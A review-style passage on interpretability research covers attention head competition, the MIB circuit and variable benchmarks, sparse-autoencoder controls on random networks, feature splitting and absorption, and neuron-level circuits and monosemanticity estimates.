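### Competition between tokens

The feature pairs for one token can't fully explain its attention weight, because the softmax makes that weight depend on the other tokens' scores too. Suppose a head gives a name a score of 4, the first token of the text 2, and one other token 0. The name gets 87% of the attention and the first token 12%. Without the name, the first token gets 88%, although its features and score have not changed. The head attends to a name if there is one and otherwise to the first token, but a list of the feature pairs for the first token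 would not reveal this rule.

Kamath and colleagues can calculate the feature pairs for every position, including those that lower a score, but have to look for the important competitors by hand. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they don't know how often heads use such rules. Franco and colleagues include the competition in their calculation, so they can identify which signals matter for a given text, but they still don't get a general rule.

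### Heads that need many feature pairs

Attention can also be hard to summarise because a head may use many feature pairs at once. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes heads with rules that use one feature at each of two tokens. It acknowledges that attention may instead depend on the balance between many positive and negative pairs, and that features from sparse autoencoders may not be the best units for such rules.

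Jermyn et al. met this problem when they tried to rebuild a head's attention map from pairs of one query feature and one key feature. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features hardly improved it. They suspect that a reasonable number of such simple pairs can't reproduce real attention maps. He et al. found something similar with Lorsa, which performed much worse when they gave its query and key vectors fewer dimensions than the original heads have.

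Restricting each feature to one output direction can also split one simple function into many features. For example, a dictionary may represent a head that copies any repeated word with separate features for "you", surnames, abbreviations and so on. Luger and colleagues think such a function might be easier to understand as a single feature with many dimensions. The head that selects answers may be an example, but nobody has yet fully described a feature of this kind.

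## Benchmarks and controls: are dictionary features the right units?

Researchers have mostly tested each of these methods on tasks they chose themselves, so it is hard to say which works best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares many of them on the same models and prompts.

The results also bear on whether the features in a sparse dictionary are atomic. Atomic features should capture the variables a model uses better than arbitrary coordinates do, and a second dictionary trained on the same model should contain mostly the same features.

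### Scoring circuits at every size

The benchmark has two tracks. The circuit track tests methods for finding the connections between components that matter for a task, such as the connection from an attention head to a later MLP layer. The variable track tests methods for finding the part of an activation that represents a given variable. The tasks are the John and Mary task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The variable track also includes part of RAVEL. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer ones with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

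Most methods in the circuit track rank all the connections. Mueller and colleagues keep the highest-ranked ones and give the others the values they have on an altered prompt. They then calculate faithfulness with the formula given earlier for sparse feature circuits, where 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. They repeat this at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure the area between the resulting curve and 1:

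$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, and $f$ is its faithfulness. A perfect method scores 0. If faithfulness were 0.5 for circuits that keep less than half of the connections and 1 for the rest, the score would be 0.25. Randomly chosen connections scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

The best method on average was a form of attribution patching that takes the gradient at several steps between the two prompts instead of once. Its scores were:

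| Task | Models | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | four | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 |
| Colour questions | three | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Easier science questions | two | 0.04 and 0.11 |
| Harder science questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 |

On several tasks, then, the circuits behave almost like the full model. This doesn't show that tiny circuits are enough, because the smallest sizes cover little of the area. A method would still score 0.05 if its circuits recovered none of the model's behaviour with less than 5% of the connections and all of it with more.

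One method in the comparison, information flow routes, is like an attention map in that it makes no interventions. It keeps a connection if what one component writes closely resembles what a later component reads. It usually did better than random choice, but on the John and Mary task it did worse in Gemma-2-2B (0.75 against 0.69) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.83 against 0.74).

### A model with a planted circuit

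A circuit can match the model's behaviour and still contain the wrong connections. To check for this, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the John and Mary task through a circuit they had specified. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

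| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best gradient method | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, replacing activations with their averages | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, replacing activations with those from the altered prompt | 0.73 |
| Random choice | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

The last result is odd because exact patching measures the effects that the gradient methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are missing. Two connections that carry the same name would both look unimportant when tested alone, as would two heads that do the same job.

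Neither explanation is fully convincing. Too few examples would add noise, which should pull a score towards 0.5, but this ranking would have scored 0.72 if reversed. Mueller and colleagues point out that the gradient methods also treat connections one at a time, yet those methods did well. A method that learns which connections to keep by considering many at once scored 0.74, below the best gradient method. Exact patching also doesn't fail on every model, since it was among the best methods for GPT-2 small on the same task.

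The planted circuit also shows that matching the model's behaviour is different from finding the right connections. Attribution patching with averages ranked the planted connections slightly better than the version with altered prompts. But it did worse on GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.29 compared with 0.03 for the altered-prompt version. Part of that gap arises because the test fills in the missing connections from altered prompts, which favours methods that do the same.

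The benchmark also allows finer circuits, which include only some coordinates of a component's output. But even a perfect ranking of the connections would not identify the features they carry.

### Finding a variable that someone has named

The variable track tests features by checking whether patching a proposed set of them has the effect predicted by a causal model. Researchers supply this model with named variables, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).

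For example, one prompt says that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with the options A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. In a second prompt, the correct option is second and has the letter T. If features from the second prompt are patched into the model's run on the first, the model should answer "B", the second letter in the first prompt, if those features represent the position, or "T" if they represent the letter.

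DAS learns its directions from the causal model. For the other methods, Mueller and colleagues used the causal model to train a mask that selects units from a fixed set. The units were principal components, the plain coordinates of the activation, or features from publicly available SAEs. The paper calls the plain coordinates neurons, but most are coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons.

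The table shows the percentage of patches that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The results for the answer's position and the carried digit are from Llama-3.1-8B, and those for the city attributes are from Gemma-2-2B.

| Patched units | Answer's position | Continent | Country | Language | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 (91) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 54 (65) |
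| Selected coordinates | 66 (73) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 38 (55) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 37 (56) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best almost everywhere, unsurprisingly, since it constructs its directions for the variable being tested. Comparing SAE features with coordinates is more informative because neither set of units was constructed for a particular variable. Averaged over layers, SAE features scored lower than coordinates in all 16 cases where the benchmark tested both. At the best layer, SAE features scored higher in three cases, by one point each.

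For the city attributes, half of the patches should leave the answer unchanged, so a patch that did nothing would score about 50. On average, patching the SAE features for "country" did no better than that.

This result counts against SAE features as the model's basic units. If the model built its representation of a country out of them, a mask should be able to assemble "country" from the right features at least as well as from arbitrary coordinates. The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the public SAEs and of the masks, and Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best training settings for any method. The result also doesn't show that the coordinates are basic units, because nothing singles out individual coordinates in the residual stream, and a mask can combine many of them into a subspace that happens to contain the variable.

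The carried-digit test shows that a benchmark's hypothesis about a model may itself be wrong. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't, so patching the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. This hardly worked in Llama, and in Gemma every method performed at chance. The models may not use a carry variable at all, or they may represent it non-linearly, and the score can't distinguish these possibilities.

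Whole heads sometimes separate variables. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and its position. The best division of these heads assigned position to three of them and identity to a fourth. Directions inside the heads worked better than this division, so whole heads were too coarse a unit even in this case.

### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. One team combined the rankings of several existing methods. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Where existing methods already scored close to 0, there was little room for improvement. On the colour questions in Qwen-2.5, for instance, the best score improved from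 0.05 to 0.04. No team reported a result for the planted circuit, so it isn't known whether the new methods find the right connections more often.

Only one team entered the variable track, with two versions of DAS that add non-linear steps. The simpler version raised the average scores in Llama-3.1-8B from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. The SAE features had scored 64, 50 and 55. The simpler version did no better than ordinary DAS on the carried digit.

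Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, a problem Sutter and colleagues had demonstrated. The more flexible of the two versions includes a small extra network during training, yet it did about as well as the simpler one. This is mildly reassuring, but they still ask for more controls. An obvious control would be to run both versions on a randomly initialised model.

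### Autoencoders trained on random networks

SAEs need the same kind of control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on models with random weights. Some of the random models had the weights from before training, and others had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

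A language model labelled 100 features per SAE, then used each label to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted words in a text. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but random networks scored lower in the smaller ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer models.

The test does give low scores when it should. In a further control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word never had the same vector twice. The scores then fell nearly to chance.

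This control suggests why random networks score so well. A random network still receives the same vector each time a word occurs, and most words are rare, so its activations contain sparse patterns that an SAE can find. For example, a feature active only on "Tuesday" is easy to label even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity is spread over tokens. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over four tokens has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers have more abstract features. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The SAEs therefore did find something different in trained models, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

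A dictionary of well-labelled features is therefore weak evidence that the model learned those features. Successful interventions are stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento by intervening on its features, which would be impossible in a random network because it has no knowledge of state capitals.

### Features that split, absorb or change with the seed

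Even in a trained model, the sparsity penalty can favour features that differ from the ones the model uses. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, for "landmark", "in Seattle" and "in Paris". A landmark in Seattle has the activation (1, 1, 0) and one in Paris has (1, 0, 1). Two different dictionaries can reconstruct both exactly. With $\lambda = 0.2$, as in the earlier example, their penalties are:

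| Features in the dictionary | Strengths for a Seattle landmark | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "landmark", "in Seattle", "in Paris" | 1, 1, 0 | 0.40 |
| "Seattle landmark", "Paris landmark" | 1.41, 0 | 0.28 |

Training favours the second dictionary, although it has no feature for "landmark". If later layers read the "landmark" coordinate, the dictionary has divided one of the model's own variables between two features, which is called feature splitting. A larger dictionary has room for more specific combinations, so it can split features further.

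Now suppose the texts also mention many landmarks in unknown places, with the activation (1, 0, 0). The dictionary then needs a general "landmark" feature, but representing the Space Needle with "Seattle landmark" alone still activates fewer features. The encoder can learn to switch the general feature off whenever "in Seattle" is present, so that it is active on most landmarks but not on those in Seattle. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of what the general one would represent. Someone who labelled the general feature from the texts that activate it most would probably not notice the exception. Removing the general feature would also leave the model's information about the Space Needle intact.

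Arora and colleagues point out that splitting and absorption can make dictionary features polysemantic, which is the problem that dictionaries were meant to solve.

The features can also depend on the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. Suppose towers and museums in Seattle and Paris are all equally common, and a dictionary has room for only three features. It could have separate features for Seattle's towers and museums and one for everything in Paris, or separate features for Paris's towers and museums and one for everything in Seattle. By symmetry, the two dictionaries have the same error and penalty, so the starting weights determine which one training finds.

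Training a second SAE with a new seed is therefore a useful control, because a feature that appears in only one run may be one of several equally good descriptions. Even a feature that appears in every run could be a product of the sparsity penalty, which would lead any successful run to learn "Seattle landmark" in the first example.

These examples show that a feature can reconstruct activations perfectly, have a clear label and appear with every seed without being a unit the model computes with. Some dictionary features may still be atomic.

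### Circuits made of neurons

Unlike SAE features, MLP neurons don't depend on a second network or its training objective. Researchers had largely given up on neurons, partly because neuron circuits seemed much larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues found that much of this difference arose because earlier work had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the layer's second matrix has mixed all the neurons together. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for subject–verb agreement were about 100 times smaller with the neurons themselves than with these output coordinates.

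They closed the remaining gap to SAEs with a better estimate of each neuron's importance. Like attribution graphs, their method makes the model linear for a given text. To do this, it also holds part of each neuron's nonlinear function fixed. It takes one backward pass instead of the previous method's ten.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference. Neuron circuits have no error terms, whereas the SAE circuits in the comparison were allowed to include them.

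Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a transcoder in Claude, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

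The results agree strikingly across two models and two kinds of unit, but they are less independent than they appear, because the researchers already knew which groups to expect and set aside over 200 neurons that also mattered. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The groups also show that a neuron can be a basic unit of the computation without being a basic unit of meaning. No single neuron in these groups stands for Dallas or Austin. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the neurons that promote "Austin" is described as responding to words ending in "un".

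### How many jobs a neuron has

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated how many neurons in Qwen3-32B have a single meaning, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Roughly 90% of the halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, a rater gave the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

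The estimate depends on what counts as one function. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one function that has branched out, but a stricter reader might count two or three. The estimate also changes with how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the estimate as a rough guide.

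Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

Written descriptions of the neurons distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The random-network results are a reason not to rely too heavily on that kind of test. A better test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, so the descriptions capture much of what the model uses these activations for.

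Shone and Dunlap, in work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could contribute a cooking concept in one text and a chess concept in another without ever contributing both together.

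They also revisited the finding from the athletes' circuit that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be readable even if it has no dedicated neuron.

### More neurons per token in larger models

A reply on the forum LessWrong disputes how far the Goodfire results go. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token if the loss may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

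| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept did not include a shared expert that is always active in the model they studied. With that expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

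In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the part that decides which expert receives each token. A neuron looks specialised if the router only sends it similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, and thinks the result might differ there.

An explanation that involves 286,000 neurons for every token is hard to use even if each neuron has a perfect label, though none of this shows that individual neurons are hard to understand. These numbers are for preserving all of a model's predictions, but a single behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for subject–verb agreement.

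In another forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished architectures, but thinks it reasonable to expect some of the results to carry over.

### What dictionaries still offer

The strongest argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal variables nobody has named, which a benchmark like MIB cannot score. Mueller and colleagues limit their conclusion to known causal variables. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, found Claude's planned rhymes through dictionary features without having named such a variable. Neurons share this advantage to some extent, because Arora and colleagues' search also runs without a named variable. Nobody has yet compared how often dictionary features and neurons reveal something unexpected that later passes a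 causal test.

Dictionaries can also describe activations outside the neurons, such as the residual stream and the outputs of attention heads. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, because superposition in the neurons would cause too much interference and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

Some Anthropic researchers still hold the older view of neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes neurons as polysemantic and dictionary learning as one remedy. It adds that even perfect features would not make a model's weights easy to read. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, a component that writes the second direction affects any component that reads the first, with a weight of −1/2, whether or not the connection is useful. Turner and colleagues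 call such connections interference weights. Even with the right units, researchers would therefore still have to tell real connections from accidental ones.

A feature can also be useful without being unique. If two dictionaries split "Texas" into different features, but changing either set switches the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, both are good tools for studying that answer. But because they disagree, neither should be treated as a list of the model's parts.

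Researchers can choose units by how well they work in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move towards practical aims. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that over the past year the team shifted its focus from fully decomposing models into interpretable components to research that can help with safety work within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.
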